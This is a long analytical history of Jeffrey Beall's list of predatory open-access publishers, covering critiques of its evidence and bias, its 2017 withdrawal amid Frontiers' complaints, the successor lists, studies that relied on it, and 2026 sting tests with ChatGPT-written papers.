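Walt Crawford, a writer on libraries and open access, tried to check whether Beall had published reasons for his listings. He searched Beall's blog from 2012 to January 2016 for any discussion of the 1,834 publishers and standalone journals then on the two main lists. Tsigaris and Teixeira da Silva report that he found something about 230 of them and no case against the other 1,604, or 87.5%.

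Crawford then graded the 230 cases by how well the blog posts supported a charge of deceptive practice.

| Crawford's verdict | Entries | Share of the 230 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strong case | 113 | 49% |
| Maybe | 43 | 19% |
| Weak case | 69 | 30% |
| No case | 5 | 2% |

By this count, Beall had made a strong public case against about 6% of everything he listed. In *Blacklists are technically infeasible, practically unreliable and unethical. Period* (LSE Impact Blog, 2017), Cameron Neylon cited Crawford's work to argue that the list fell below minimum scholarly standards of consistency and validation.

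The 87.5% figure measures only documentation, though, and an entry without a blog post could still be correct. Beall had evidence he did not publish, and he would hardly have had time to write up 1,834 cases. Crawford was also a determined critic of Beall, who objected to librarians relying on Crawford's self-published journal. *Did the Research Faculty…* appeared in a journal from MDPI, a publisher Beall had once listed.

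Crawford's inspection of the journals supports the list more than his count of blog posts does. In *Open-Access Journals* (2015), he reports visiting 6,498 journals that were on Beall's 2014 lists, or belonged to publishers on them, and were not in the DOAJ. More than 2,000 were just names, with no published articles. He was able to analyse 3,275, of which he considered 916 obviously questionable, 874 in need of further checking and 279 apparently good. The other 1,206 included journals that had died, were dying or published only sparsely or erratically. Crawford, who called the list "a subjective sideshow", therefore rated fewer than one in ten of the journals he could analyse as apparently good. Like Beall, he judged them mainly by what he could see on their websites.

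The journals that Crawford thought good or worth checking made up about a third of those he analysed, but they published 38,673 articles in 2013, roughly half of the group's output. Many of the worst journals published little or nothing. A paper from a listed journal was therefore more likely to come from one whose listing was doubtful than one would expect from counting journals.

A later count supports the same conclusion. Cites & Insights (2016), Crawford's journal, counted at most 255,183 articles published in 2014 by everything on Beall's lists, far fewer than the 420,000 that Shen and Björk had estimated from a sample. Only 29,947 of the 255,183, about 12%, were in journals where Crawford thought someone had made a legitimate case against the journal or its publisher.

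### Open access and poorer countries

Critics also argued that Beall's mistakes were not random. Some accused him of bias against open access itself. His list covered only open-access publishers, although subscription journals can deceive people too. Rick Anderson, who had praised the criteria in 2013, wrote in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Deceptive Publishing* (2015) that the only reason he could think of for leaving out subscription journals was Beall's opposition to the open-access movement. Berger and Cirasella noted in *Beyond Beall's List* that Beall had praised the "consistent high quality" of Elsevier, a subscription publisher that had published fake journals. They also accused him of treating open access as if it always meant charging authors, when 63% of DOAJ journals charged nothing in January 2015.

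Beall told Esposito that there was nothing really wrong with the author-pays model in theory, and that many hundreds of open-access journals and publishers were not on his lists. Restricting a list to one kind of publisher does not make its entries wrong, but it does harm when readers infer that everything outside its scope is safe. Bohannon's sting could not correct that impression because he sent no papers to subscription journals, which Davis criticised. Olivarez and colleagues provide some evidence against it, since most of the respected journals in their sample were not open access and more than half of the sample met at least one of Beall's criteria.

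Franciszek Krawczyk and Emanuel Kulczycki, one of the researchers behind the Szust test, reviewed 280 English-language publications to see how they distinguished predatory journals from open-access ones or confused the two. According to the abstract in Library Learning Space (2020), they found that Beall's influence was profound. Their review covers how people wrote about predatory publishing, so it does not show which of his entries were mistaken.

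Some entries fell outside the list's own definition, which covered predatory open-access publishers. Of the 6,498 journals Crawford visited, he judged that 413 were not open access, though they may still have been bad journals.

The charge of bias against publishers in poorer countries is more serious. Stuart Yeates collected examples from Beall's blog in *After Beall's 'List of predatory publishers'*. Beall had called Hyderabad, in India, "one of the most corrupt cities on earth" and advised universities to be especially wary of any business there. He introduced a group of Turkish publishers by remarking on the decline of academic integrity in Turkey. Yeates found no comparable remarks in Beall's coverage of Russian journals, despite well-documented plagiarism in Russian academic publishing. Beall also listed a service that operated entirely in Arabic and another that operated mainly in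 Polish, with no sign that he could read either language or had asked someone who could.

He also made factual mistakes about the developing world. In 2015 he dismissed SciELO, a large platform for Latin American journals, partly on the grounds that two major indexes, Web of Science and Scopus, did not cover it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2015) pointed out that this was incorrect.

In Bohannon's test, journals based in India accepted the fake paper 64 times and rejected it 15 times, while those based in the United States accepted it 29 times and rejected it 26 times. This difference is limited support for Beall's suspicion, because nearly half of the publishers in the sample came from his list. If Beall looked harder for bad publishers in India than elsewhere, the sample would contain more of them. Even if the Indian figure were typical, it would be no reason to distrust the 15 journals that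 rejected the paper.

Hindawi, in Cairo, shows how this kind of suspicion can go wrong. Beall had listed some of its journals and later removed them. When Bohannon submitted his paper to one of Hindawi's journals, the reviewers identified the paper's glaring faults and rejected it. An editor suggested another Hindawi journal, which also rejected it. Paul Peters, the company's chief strategy officer, admitted to Science that "we looked amateurish" when the company started expanding into open access in 2004. By 2013 Hindawi was handling more than 25,000 articles a year, about twice as many as the 1,336 smallest active journals in Crawford's survey published in total that year. A single mistake about a publisher of that size could therefore outweigh many correct entries.

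### Who needed the list

The strongest argument for the list is that it helped people who had nobody else to ask. Bohannon's investigation began with Aline Noutcha, a biologist at the University of Port Harcourt in Nigeria, who submitted a paper to a journal whose publisher did not mention fees on its website. The publisher accepted the paper and then asked her for $150. She had no credit card, and a friend in the United States paid a reduced fee of $90 for her. A researcher at a rich university could have asked a librarian about the journal before submitting. Beall told Esposito that people in developing countries found his lists especially valuable, which seems plausible because most of the people who published in these journals were in those countries.

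Professional groups recommended the list too. In *Response to “Beyond Beall’s List”*, Beall quoted a British Medical Journal editorial that called it helpful and a joint statement by nursing editors that called it "a reliable resource". The obvious free alternative in 2013 was the DOAJ, but nearly half of the DOAJ publishers in Bohannon's test accepted a worthless paper. The DOAJ responded by removing 114 journals and making the rest reapply, but too late to help anyone choosing a journal in 2013.

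A warning that is often right is useful to an author in Noutcha's position, who can usually send the paper to another journal if the warning is wrong. An author who had already published could not move the paper, so if a university refused credit for it because Beall had wrongly listed the journal, the author could not recover that credit by choosing another journal. Researchers in poorer countries, whom the list helped most, were also among those it could hurt most, because they were more likely to have published in the journals that Beall distrusted.

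### Which entries were reliable

The most reliable entries were those where Beall had published evidence of a specific deception, such as a fake impact factor or a journal name that misrepresented where the journal came from. Readers could check these claims, and none of the respected journals in the *Format Aside* study met the criteria for these two deceptions. Even Crawford accepted 113 of the published cases as strong.

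Entries based on an amateurish website, a narrow editorial board or a missing preservation policy were much less reliable, because honest journals often have the same shortcomings. Entries for large publishers were also much less reliable, because one label covered journals of very different quality. Beall's remarks about Hyderabad and Turkey are a reason to be more cautious about entries from places he already distrusted.

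Most entries had no published case, so a user could not tell which kind they were.

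## 2015 to 2017: why the list was withdrawn

Publishers began threatening to sue Beall in 2013, and he maintained the list for almost four more years. He took it down in January 2017, around the time his university opened a research misconduct case against him. Beall blamed pressure from the university, which denied pressuring him.

### The legal threats

In February 2013, the Canadian Center of Science and Education accused Beall of defamation. Hughes reports that it wanted to be taken off the list and paid $10,000 for legal fees and damages. Its threat probably prompted the appeals board. That May, OMICS demanded $1 billion under India's Information Technology Act. India's Supreme Court struck down the relevant section two years later, in an unrelated case. Neither publisher seems to have carried out its threat.

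In August 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sued OMICS. It alleged that OMICS had misled researchers about its journals' peer review, impact factors, indexing and editorial boards, misrepresented its conferences, and failed to disclose its fees. OMICS called the allegations baseless. In November 2017 a federal court in Nevada ordered OMICS to stop the alleged misrepresentations and state its fees clearly while the case continued.

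The charges closely match the practices Beall had been warning researchers about. They also suggest why OMICS's threat was weaker than it sounded. A publisher that fakes peer review takes a risk by suing someone for saying so, because the defendant can ask the court to see the reviews.

Other publishers put pressure on Beall's employer. The one whose appeal reached the board on 9 October 2015 also emailed the university's president, complaining that Beall was misusing public property by working on the blog during office hours and using his university email address. Beall recalled that some publishers took officials' addresses from the university's website and sent them all accusations about his ethics. He thought the publishers hoped to annoy the officials into silencing him "just to make them stop". This cost much less than a lawsuit and didn't require the publishers to prove anything.

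Some of the attacks were anonymous. In December 2012 an online campaign tried to make it look as if Beall was extorting money from publishers to reconsider their listings. A website created in 2014 called him an "academic terrorist" and a drug addict. When Inside Higher Ed asked about that site in 2017, a university spokeswoman had not heard of it and passed the information to the university's lawyers.

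For years the university supported Beall. It turned away dozens of complaints about him, and in 2014 CU Connections, a University of Colorado news site, ran a friendly profile of him. The university eventually accepted a complaint from Frontiers, a much more respectable publisher than OMICS.

### A doubtful listing

Beall had once decided not to list Frontiers, an open-access publisher in Lausanne, Switzerland, founded by the neuroscientists Henry and Kamila Markram. Harris, in *Frontiers responds to 'Beall's list' post*, quotes an earlier blog post in which Beall wrote that Frontiers "does not meet the criteria for inclusion as a predatory publisher", although he regularly received complaints about its spamming and editorial practices. Kamila Markram told Harris that these were growing pains. Frontiers used an algorithm to invite reviewers ten at a time, and she admitted that the algorithm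 was only as good as the keywords people had entered about their interests.

By 2015 the complaints were more serious. In May, Frontiers sacked almost all of its chief medical editors after they signed a manifesto for editorial independence, according to For Better Science (2015), a blog by the journalist Leonid Schneider. The scientist who blogs as deevybee (2015) concluded that Frontiers had let the profit motive dominate. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open access at a crossroads* (2015) was more ambivalent, noting that researchers had publicly criticised Frontiers' peer review but that the company also published some very reputable journals. Holtzbrinck, the parent company of Nature Publishing Group, had invested in Frontiers in 2013.

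Beall added Frontiers to the list in October 2015, the same month he removed MDPI. He announced the addition in a tweet citing "wide disapproval from scientists". Paul Basken wrote the fullest account of what followed, in The Chronicle of Higher Education. He reports that the charges Beall relied on included poor peer review, mass solicitation of authors, and papers on disputed subjects such as creationism and climate change. One paper questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and the journal declined to retract it.

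These were good reasons for an author to be wary of Frontiers, but weaker evidence that the company was predatory, since they did not show that it had skipped peer review or hidden its fees. Scientists' disapproval most closely matched the "back-channel" feedback that Beall's criteria allowed as additional evidence. A commenter on For Better Science's *Frontiers Christmas Carol* (2016) quoted Beall as saying he had not directly called Frontiers predatory, because "my lists are broader than that". If the quotation is accurate, he was no longer following the definition in the list's heading.

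Other assessments were also mixed. The Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association investigated complaints about Frontiers and found that it met the membership criteria. *Predatory journals in Scopus* (2017), a study that used Beall's List, said that Frontiers did not look like a fraudulent publisher that would print anything for money. Cabells, a company that sells journal directories, put Frontiers on neither its blocklist nor its allowlist. That seems reasonable, but Beall had no way to express such a judgment after he gave up the Watchlist.

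### From Denver to the blank page

Frederick Fenter, the executive editor of Frontiers, issued a statement condemning Beall's "dubious actions", then flew to Denver in December 2015. *Frontiers Christmas Carol* describes a courteous approach to Beall. Fenter wrote to ask how he analysed publishers and assured him that Frontiers had "no intention of taking legal action". On 14 December, Fenter and a colleague met Beall at the library, gave a presentation and answered his questions. Beall left Frontiers on the list.

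According to Basken, Fenter went to Denver to ask the university for sanctions against Beall. He called the listing an "absurd and slanderous action" that implicated the university, and he wanted an investigation. He could have made this complaint on the same visit as the request for sanctions, or separately. Beall may not have known about the complaint when Schneider wrote his account three weeks later.

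For Better Science's *Frontiers* (2017) adds that in August 2016 Fenter and loyal editors of Frontiers journals campaigned for the university to punish Beall or make him remove the listing. Schneider was a fierce critic of Frontiers, and his article gets some dates wrong. It gives January 2016 for the opening of the misconduct case but places the Denver visit that led to the case in December 2016.

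The table gives the most likely order of events.

| Date | Event | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Beall lists Frontiers | Public |
| December 2015 | Fenter visits Denver | Two accounts, which differ on his purpose |
| August 2016 | Fenter and Frontiers editors campaign against Beall | One account, by a critic of Frontiers |
| 3 January 2017 | Beall publishes his annual update | Public |
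| Around January 2017 | The university opens a misconduct case | Confirmed by the university, exact date unknown |
| 15 January 2017 | Readers find the blog empty | Widely reported |
| August or early September 2017 | The case ends with no findings | Confirmed by the university, exact date unknown |

Basken writes that the university opened the case about a year after Fenter's visit and that it lasted seven months. A spokeswoman told him that it had ended "in recent weeks", and his article appeared on 12 September 2017, so the case would have started in January or early February. Since Basken also writes that Beall deleted the list almost immediately in response, January is more likely, unless Beall acted on advance warning.

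Beall does not seem to have been winding down the blog. He published the annual update on 3 January and was still posting about predatory journals on Facebook on 10 January, as Science Chronicle (2017) noted. He had planned a post for 12 January about a journal that accepted a joke paper in less than a week. The content had already disappeared by then, according to The Conversation's *Who will keep predatory science journals at bay…*. Most reports date the disappearance to Sunday 15 January, but that may only be when people noticed. Either way, he seems to have made the decision within a few days.

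Visitors found a message saying the service was no longer available. Beall's faculty page had also gone, and he declined to comment. *Two Reports* (infoDOCKET, 2017) quotes press coverage of speculation about hackers or a lawsuit. *Beall's list of predatory open access journals* (Watson, 2017) still reported rumours of legal threats at the end of February.

### The competing accounts

On 17 January the university announced that Beall "has decided to no longer maintain or publish" his blog and would pursue new areas of research. It praised his work and did not mention a misconduct case.

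Lacey Earle of Cabells gave a different explanation, tweeting that Beall "was forced to shut down blog due to threats and politics" without saying who had made the threats. Debunking Denialism's *What happened to Jeffrey Beall's list of allegedly predatory publishers* (2017) reproduced the tweet in a running log of the disappearance. Cabells had been working with Beall and was preparing its own blocklist, so Earle may have known more than most. Her company also stood to gain if a free competitor disappeared, though it denied that its product had anything to do with the closure.

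In June 2017, Beall wrote that he had shut down the blog "facing intense pressure from my employer" and fearing for his job. The university told Times Higher Education that it knew of nobody there who had asked him to take the site down, and that his tenured position "was never in jeopardy" over his research on predatory publishers (*Journals blacklist creator blames university for website closure*, 2017).

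These statements are partly compatible, since a university can open a misconduct case without asking anyone to delete a website, and the person under investigation can still feel pressed to delete it. The university's assurance that Beall's work had not put his job at risk is harder to accept, because by Basken's chronology a misconduct case about that work was still open in June. Basken writes that Beall faced the threat of dismissal despite having tenure. The university's statement left out the case, the best explanation for Beall's fear, though the spokeswoman may have had to keep it confidential while it was open.

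Beall also accused his supervisor of making threats. He told Basken that he worked in a cubicle like a student's study carrel and feared every day that the supervisor would make his conditions much worse. The university replied that other librarians had similar workspaces and that its leaders and lawyers knew of "no documented cases of internal threats". Shea Swauger, who had supervised Beall since July 2015, responded in *Open access, power, and privilege*, published in College & Research Libraries News in December 2017. Swauger denied ever pressuring Beall to stop or threatening his employment, and offered to support him if he brought the blog back, but admitted often disagreeing with him profoundly.

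In a 2018 interview Beall repeated that the supervisor had harassed him and called the misconduct investigation an attack by the university. Without records or witnesses, an outsider cannot tell which man to believe about the threats. The university did confirm that it had investigated Beall for misconduct and taken no action against him. It's not known what the full complaint contained, what evidence the investigators examined, or whether anyone told Beall that he might lose his job.

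### What ended the list

Frontiers has since blamed the withdrawal on the list's own faults. *Article Retraction Request* (2021), a letter from Frontiers demanding the retraction of a study that had used the list, asserts that Beall withdrew the list "following the outcome of an investigation for ethical misconduct". In fact, the list disappeared about seven months before the investigation ended with no findings against him. The letter also claims that Beall disavowed the list's legitimacy by withdrawing it, but in June 2017 he was still dismissing publishers' complaints about his work as "false accusations".

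So no finding of inaccuracy led to the list's withdrawal. The investigation did not prove the list accurate either, because it concerned Beall's conduct as a researcher. The investigators probably did not check all 1,155 publishers, and they may not even have decided whether Frontiers belonged on the list.

However, the list's weaknesses probably helped Frontiers. The university told Basken that it had accepted the complaint on the grounds that Beall's scholarship was "unethical and flawed". That charge would have been easier to answer if Beall had published his reasons for each entry and had not previously written that Frontiers did not meet his criteria.

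The evidence that outside pressure ended the list is much stronger. Retraction Watch's *Authors object after Springer Nature journal cedes to publisher Frontiers demand for retraction* (2021) states that Fenter's criticisms prompted the university's investigation, which agrees with what the university told Basken. Publishers had been attacking Beall since at least 2013, but a billion-dollar legal threat and dozens of complaints to his employer had not stopped him. The difference in 2017 was that the university agreed to investigate.

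That decision mattered so much because Beall had no other institution behind him. The university employed him, but it did not publish the list or share responsibility for its contents. The appeals board only gave advice, its members were anonymous, and Hughes had resigned two months earlier. If a library association had published the list, Frontiers could still have complained about Beall, but another editor could have kept the list online during the investigation, and the association's lawyers could have answered the publishers.

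Complaining about the list therefore meant complaining about one named person, whose employer gained little from defending it. Tenure protects professors who express unpopular opinions, but a university can still dismiss a tenured professor found to have committed research misconduct. Treating the list as scholarship had given Beall a claim to academic freedom, but it also let Frontiers ask the university to judge his work by the standards of research.

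Beall would have struggled to find an association willing to take over the list. In 2013 he published an attack on the open-access movement, accusing it of wanting to deny freedom of the press to companies it disliked. Esposito, who still admired the list, wrote that Beall had "crossed the line". Many librarians supported open access, and Beall later recalled that academic librarians attacked him more than anyone else did.

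Money was another difficulty. The Scholarly Kitchen (2017) expected Cabells to maintain its blocklist more consistently than Beall had, because Cabells could assign staff to the job. But Cabells told Basken that it could not afford to give its blocklist away. Beall could offer his for free because he did much of the work in his own time, often starting at four in the morning.

### Why Frontiers was harder to resist than OMICS

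A small fraudulent publisher that charges under $200 a paper has little to spend on fighting a listing. According to *Frontiers*, the company of that name charges about $2,500 per article. If a listing put off 1,000 papers a year, an invented figure, Frontiers would lose $2.5 million in fees. A trip to Denver and a year of letters to the university would cost far less.

Frontiers also had scientists on its side. The listing reflected on its journals' editors and authors, and some of them defended Frontiers publicly, including Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who edited for one of the journals. Björn Brembs, a neurobiologist and former Frontiers editor, called Beall and everyone who took him seriously "insane". A university is likely to pay more attention to established researchers than to the unknown owner of a journal.

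More importantly, Frontiers had a case that deserved an answer. It could point to reputable journals, membership of publishing associations and Beall's earlier verdict, whereas any official could have dismissed a complaint from the supposedly American journal that named Tony Montana as an editor. The university's spokeswoman described Frontiers' complaint as "unique in its composition, length, detail, and complexity".

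Beall could therefore face his strongest opponents over the listings that were hardest to defend. He could have protected himself by leaving out large publishers whose cases were doubtful, but he would have held small publishers to a stricter standard because they could not fight back. Authors would also have had no warning about companies that published thousands of papers a year.

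## 2017 to 2026: copies, successors and studies built on the list

Beall emptied his blog in January 2017, but other people had saved the list, and universities continued to send researchers to it. Morehead State University tells library users that the Internet Archive still holds a copy. The Lafayette Library recommends another copy "with some recent additions". IIUM's *Predatory Journals and Publishers* (2021), a page from a Malaysian university, reproduces the names. KSPU's *List of Publishers* (2016) also kept the invitation for publishers to appeal, although Beall no longer hears appeals.

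Someone else seems to have taken over the address of Beall's old blog. Predatory Publishing's *What is Beall's List?* identifies the new owner as Stef Brezgov, who reposted part of the contents. Old links to the blog may therefore lead to a page that Beall doesn't control.

The copy that most people now use belongs to an anonymous postdoctoral researcher in Europe. It lists the entries of 15 January 2017 separately from later additions. According to Newsjunkie, an unsigned summary that gets some other details wrong, the researcher promised only to update links and add notes, and did not expect to match the scale of Beall's work.

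Kakamad, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Predatory publishing lists*, reviewed ten lists of suspect journals and counted 1,163 publishers in the original part of this copy and 1,362 in the current version, last updated in December 2024. The copy therefore gained 199 publishers in almost eight years, whereas Beall's own count rose by 232 in 2016.

Anonymity protects the researcher from the kind of complaint that Frontiers made to Beall's employer. But it also means a publisher disputing an entry does not know who is judging it or whether that person has relevant expertise.

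### What a frozen list gets wrong

Publishers change after a curator stops watching them. Kendall and Linacre (2022), in *Predatory Journals: Revisiting Beall's Research*, revisited the first 18 publishers Beall had analysed, between 2009 and 2012. He had classified all but one as predatory. Sage had since bought and absorbed one of them, Libertas Academica. Taylor & Francis had bought another, Dove Medical Press, which kept its name, and three publishers had vanished.

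The other thirteen published 1,650 journals, compared with 1,328 for all 18 publishers a decade earlier. Kendall and Linacre took the 24% increase as a sign that the problem was getting worse, though they thought a few very large publishers might account for most of it. OMICS alone accounts for more than the whole increase. It grew from 63 journals to 742, while the total for the other publishers fell from 1,265 to 908.

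Kendall and Linacre sorted the thirteen surviving publishers into four categories, using public data instead of their own impressions. They put two in the most reputable category, one in the second, four in the third and six in the worst. The top two may have improved, or Beall may have been wrong about them from the start, but a user of the frozen list would treat them the same as OMICS. Kendall and Linacre were not entirely independent, because Cabells, which sells a competing list, supplied some of their data and employed Linacre during the research.

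By the end of 2024, about half of the websites on the full list could no longer be reached. Bolshete, Bolshete and Mate, in *Persistence and Indexing of Predatory Journals and Publishers*, tried every link in the archived list and found that those of 624 of 1,163 publishers and 617 of 1,310 standalone journals failed. These entries do little harm to authors, who cannot submit a paper to a journal that has closed, but they make the list look more comprehensive than it is.

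The surviving entries are harder to interpret. Of the 693 standalone journals still online, 461 had published something in 2024, and 154 stated on their websites that at least one recognised database indexed them. Some of these journals may have reformed, but others may have falsely claimed to be indexed, which was one of the practices Beall had warned about. Bolshete and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell which journals had improved.

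A list that is no longer updated can also cover journals that its curator never saw. Richtig, Berger and colleagues (2023), in *Predatory journals: Perception, impact and use of Beall's list*, visited the listed publishers' websites in 2018 and 2019. The 755 usable sites offered 22,677 journals, including 1,215 from one publisher. Beall had listed the publishers by name, so a reader who applies the list today rejects every journal they have launched since, whether or not anyone has examined it.

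Publishers founded after January 2017 are missing from the original list, and the anonymous researcher has added few of them. Asaf (2026), in *"AI Slop" Papers Published Under Prominent Academics' Names*, reported that a group of little-known journals had been publishing machine-written papers under the names of professors who had not written them. Fraud has become easier because anyone can now fill a new journal with such papers in a few days, and a list from 2017 does not help identify that journal.

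Most of Beall's entries came without reasons, which makes them hard for a successor to recheck. *Caution with the continued use of Jeffrey Beall's "predatory" open access publishing* objects that the public therefore cannot validate his claims. For the same reason, nobody can correct them properly. If Beall had recorded that a publisher invented an editor, a successor could check whether that editor's name is still there. Without the reason, the successor has to investigate the publisher from scratch or leave the entry alone.

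### A study built on the list

Researchers also kept using the list as data. The economists Vít Macháček and Martin Srholec used it to study which countries' researchers published most in predatory journals. They searched Scopus, a large database of research papers. Many universities treat a journal's inclusion in Scopus as a sign of quality.

Macháček and Srholec (2021), in *Predatory publishing in Scopus*, looked up the names on Beall's lists in a directory of periodicals and found identification numbers for 3,293 journals. They searched Scopus for those numbers and found 324 journals. This let them calculate what share of each country's papers appeared in these journals, and use regression to see which characteristics of a country were associated with higher shares.

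An earlier version, *Predatory Publications in Scopus* (Macháček and Srholec, 2019), gave shares of 18% for Kazakhstan and Indonesia, 11% for Malaysia, 10% for India and 7% for Nigeria. The United States had only 0.67%, but that was more than 16,000 articles. iSchools' *News Feature* reports that middle-income countries did worst, and quotes Macháček and Srholec as saying they could "only speculate" that differences in how countries evaluate research were the main cause.

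The journal *Scientometrics* published the study on 7 February 2021. On 6 May, Frederick Fenter of Frontiers, one of the publishers in the analysis, wrote to the editor-in-chief, Wolfgang Glänzel. Fenter, who had complained to Beall's university five years earlier, wanted the paper retracted immediately. Retraction Watch, which obtained the letter, reports that he spent most of it attacking Beall's List, which he called "biased, unreliable, unvalidated, and unavailable".

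Macháček and Srholec replied on 19 May. They acknowledged that the list had limitations and said their paper had acknowledged this too. But they argued that researchers had used the list in the same way in many respected journals, including in three earlier *Scientometrics* papers, and that it had become the dominant source of data in the field. They could not see why using it should suddenly be grounds for retraction.

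Glänzel sent the published paper out for a new round of peer review. The authors received the comments on 2 July and replied ten days later, complaining that the reviewers were unusually aggressive and asking for reviewers who had not already published criticism of Beall's lists. On 17 August Glänzel told them he would retract the paper, and the notice appeared on 6 September.

*Retraction Note to* (Macháček and Srholec, 2022) gives the editor's grounds for the retraction. It carries the authors' names, although they opposed it. According to the editor, the regression had no control group. The findings relied on a "so-called blacklist" with no set of good journals for comparison, and Scopus could not serve as one because it covers journals of every kind. The paper also generalized too much about authors from some regions, and its analysis was restricted to English, Spanish, French and Arabic.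 Glänzel offered the authors the chance to submit a reworked version.

Some of these grounds are weak. The study compared countries, so it is not obvious what a control group would have added. The complaint about languages looks like a misreading. A reader pointed out under the Retraction Watch article that the four languages were those spoken in the researchers' home countries, which the study used as one possible explanation for the differences. The study did not exclude papers in other languages.

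Members of the journal's editorial board objected to the retraction. Ismael Rafols considered resigning. He argued that, under the Committee on Publication Ethics guidelines, a journal should retract a paper only after showing that errors make its findings unreliable. Rafols thought nobody had shown this, and that a correction would have been enough. Cassidy Sugimoto, who was president of the field's main professional society, wrote to the board that "the interests of private stakeholders have overridden scientific standards". Srholec called the retraction political and "likely driven by business interests". Retraction Watch got no immediate response from Glänzel or Fenter.

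The paper came out again in 2022 in *Quantitative Science Studies*. In its acknowledgements, as quoted by a reader of Retraction Watch, the authors say that *Scientometrics* retracted the original "following pressure by Frontiers" and on dubious grounds. The disagreement about the paper's data remains.

### How the label passed into other work

Fenter had an obvious interest in discrediting the list, and a retraction was too severe. But the notice left out a better objection to the study. Beall had admitted that he was more suspicious of new publishers from some countries than from others. If he searched some countries more closely, the results would wrongly show that as a difference between the countries' researchers.

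Suppose two countries each produce 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 are in journals that fake peer review. Beall has searched hard among the publishers popular in the first country, and his list catches 800 of the bad papers. He has paid less attention to publishers popular in the second, and the list catches 200. A study based on the list would report rates of 8% and 2%, although the true rate is 10% in both countries. A regression might then link the gap to income or language. Adding a control group of good journals would not expose the mistake. Somebody would have to check the journals without using Beall's labels.

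This probably does not explain the main finding. Kazakhstan's share was about 27 times that of the United States, and Beall's search would have had to be very uneven to produce all of that difference. But the order of countries with similar shares, such as Malaysia and India, could easily depend on which publishers he happened to notice.

Macháček and Srholec were right that many others had used the list, but each new study showed only that the list was convenient. Shen and Björk acknowledged this in 2015, saying that it would have been practically impossible to draw up their own criteria and search the internet for matching journals. Teixeira da Silva, Moradzade and colleagues (2022), in *An Integrated Paradigm Shift to Deal With 'Predatory Publishing'*, criticise several papers that relied heavily on the list but credit Beall with advancing the discussion.

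Later works tend to drop the qualifications attached to the list and to figures based on it. Macháček and Srholec quoted the cautious heading of Beall's list in their abstract, but their title simply said "predatory". Telfer School of Management's *The Fake News of Science*, an article for a general audience, reports that "some estimate" predatory journals publish more than 400,000 studies every year. The figure probably comes from Shen and Björk's estimate for 2014, but the article doesn't mention that date or that the estimate depends on one librarian's judgment. It also omits Crawford's much lower count.

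Users may not know which version of the list they have. Richtig and colleagues worked from a capture dated 30 July 2017, six months after Beall emptied his blog, so somebody else must have put the captured page online. Bolshete and colleagues counted 1,310 standalone journals in the original part of the anonymous copy, while Kakamad and colleagues report 1,478.

Kakamad and colleagues found that four of the ten lists they reviewed gave Beall's List as their primary source. A researcher who finds a journal in two of these four lists may take this as confirmation, but both curators could have copied the same unexplained entry.

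In a recent project, Daniel Acuña and colleagues trained a computer program to spot dubious journals, using labels based on the DOAJ instead of Beall's list. Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals* reports that they analysed about 15,000 journals. Acuña told Beadle in a Technology Networks interview that the team avoided the loaded word "predatory". It called a journal questionable if the DOAJ had removed it for certain stated reasons. The directory's mistakes would pass into the program, as Beall's would have, but readers can at least check the stated reason for each removal.

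### Fake papers in 2026

This does not show that the listed journals have become respectable. Daniel Stockemer and Farah Fakri, of the University of Ottawa, recently tested 144 suspect journals for an article in *PS: Political Science & Politics*. They found the journals through spam emails, Beall's List and a specialised database. The Brazilian blogger Pędłowski (2026) describes the test in *Revistas predatórias abrem as porteiras para artigos feitos por ChatGPT*.

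Stockemer and Fakri sent undergraduate course essays to some of the journals. The essays, mostly written in the first years of study, contributed nothing new to research. They sent ten engineering case studies, written entirely by ChatGPT, to the other journals. Each was about 800 words long, with technical inconsistencies and references to publications that do not exist.

| | Student essays | ChatGPT papers |
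|---|---:|---:|
| Journals that received a paper | 76 | 68 |
| Accepted or published it | 40 | 46 |
| Rejected it | 11 | 4 |
| Reached no decision | 25 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate among journals that decided | 78% | 92% |
| Acceptance rate among all journals | 53% | 68% |

A journal of clinical and medical images published an essay on the debt crisis in the Global South. Another journal accepted a paper generated with ChatGPT after the submitters falsely declared that they had not used AI, and it told them the paper had passed the plagiarism check. Such a check looks for copied text, so a newly generated paper with invented references can easily pass.

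The acceptance rates among journals that reached a decision are close to the 82% that Bohannon found for Beall's publishers in 2013. But Stockemer and Fakri tested no reputable journals for comparison, and they found many of their journals through spam, which only active publishers send. Their results are strong evidence about the journals that accepted the papers, but weaker evidence about the accuracy of Beall's list, which was only one of their three sources of journals.

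In *Predatory Publication of AI-Generated Research Papers*, Burgiss, Tatum and colleagues probed 256 journals, all taken from Beall's List or from Kscien's, a newer list based on it. Of these, 55 accepted or published papers written by ChatGPT. That is about one in five, far below the 68% in the Ottawa test. The difference may be partly because published lists contain many journals that no longer respond.

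### Who runs the successors

Most of the lists that Kakamad and colleagues reviewed started after Beall's disappeared. The smallest named 24 journals and the largest 29,020, which suggests that their curators were not all looking for the same thing. The reviewers have a stake in the subject because they belong to Kscien, a research organisation in Iraqi Kurdistan that runs one of the lists.

The table compares that list with three better-known alternatives. Cabells launched Predatory Reports, a commercial blocklist, in 2017. Norway added Level X, a category for suspected predatory journals, to its public register of journals and publishers in 2021. The DOAJ is an allowlist, so it has no entries for bad journals, but it can reject a journal or remove one already listed.

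| | Who decides | Reasons for an entry | Cost to the user | How a journal can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cabells' Predatory Reports | A company team whose members are not named | Recorded against 74 criteria, for subscribers | Institutional subscription | Appeal to Cabells |
| Kscien's List | A committee of 25 researchers | 17 general criteria | Free | Appeal to Kscien |
| Norway's level X | A government body | No list of criteria found in the review | Free | Appeal to the register |
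| DOAJ | The directory's reviewers | Stated for removals | Free | Apply again |

Cabells fixed the worst omission in Beall's list by recording which criteria each journal had failed to meet. It also groups the criteria by severity, so a missing preservation policy can count for less than an invented editor. But Cabells sometimes carelessly lists the same criterion more than once in an entry, and it does not routinely reassess journals it has already listed.

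The larger problem is access. Kakamad and colleagues cite earlier work showing that individual researchers cannot subscribe to Predatory Reports, and they found no information about discounts for institutions in poorer countries. A Retraction Watch reader complained that their library had declined to subscribe and that Cabells offered no way to pay for a single query. Someone like Aline Noutcha, who had trouble paying a $150 fee, probably could not consult Predatory Reports.

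A public register avoids that problem, and a government body is harder to intimidate than a librarian who runs a blog. Norway created level X after researchers expressed concern about MDPI, a publisher that Beall had listed and then removed. The register can put doubtful cases in level X, an option Beall lost when he abandoned his Watchlist. Level X may have the same weakness if universities treat suspicion as proof.

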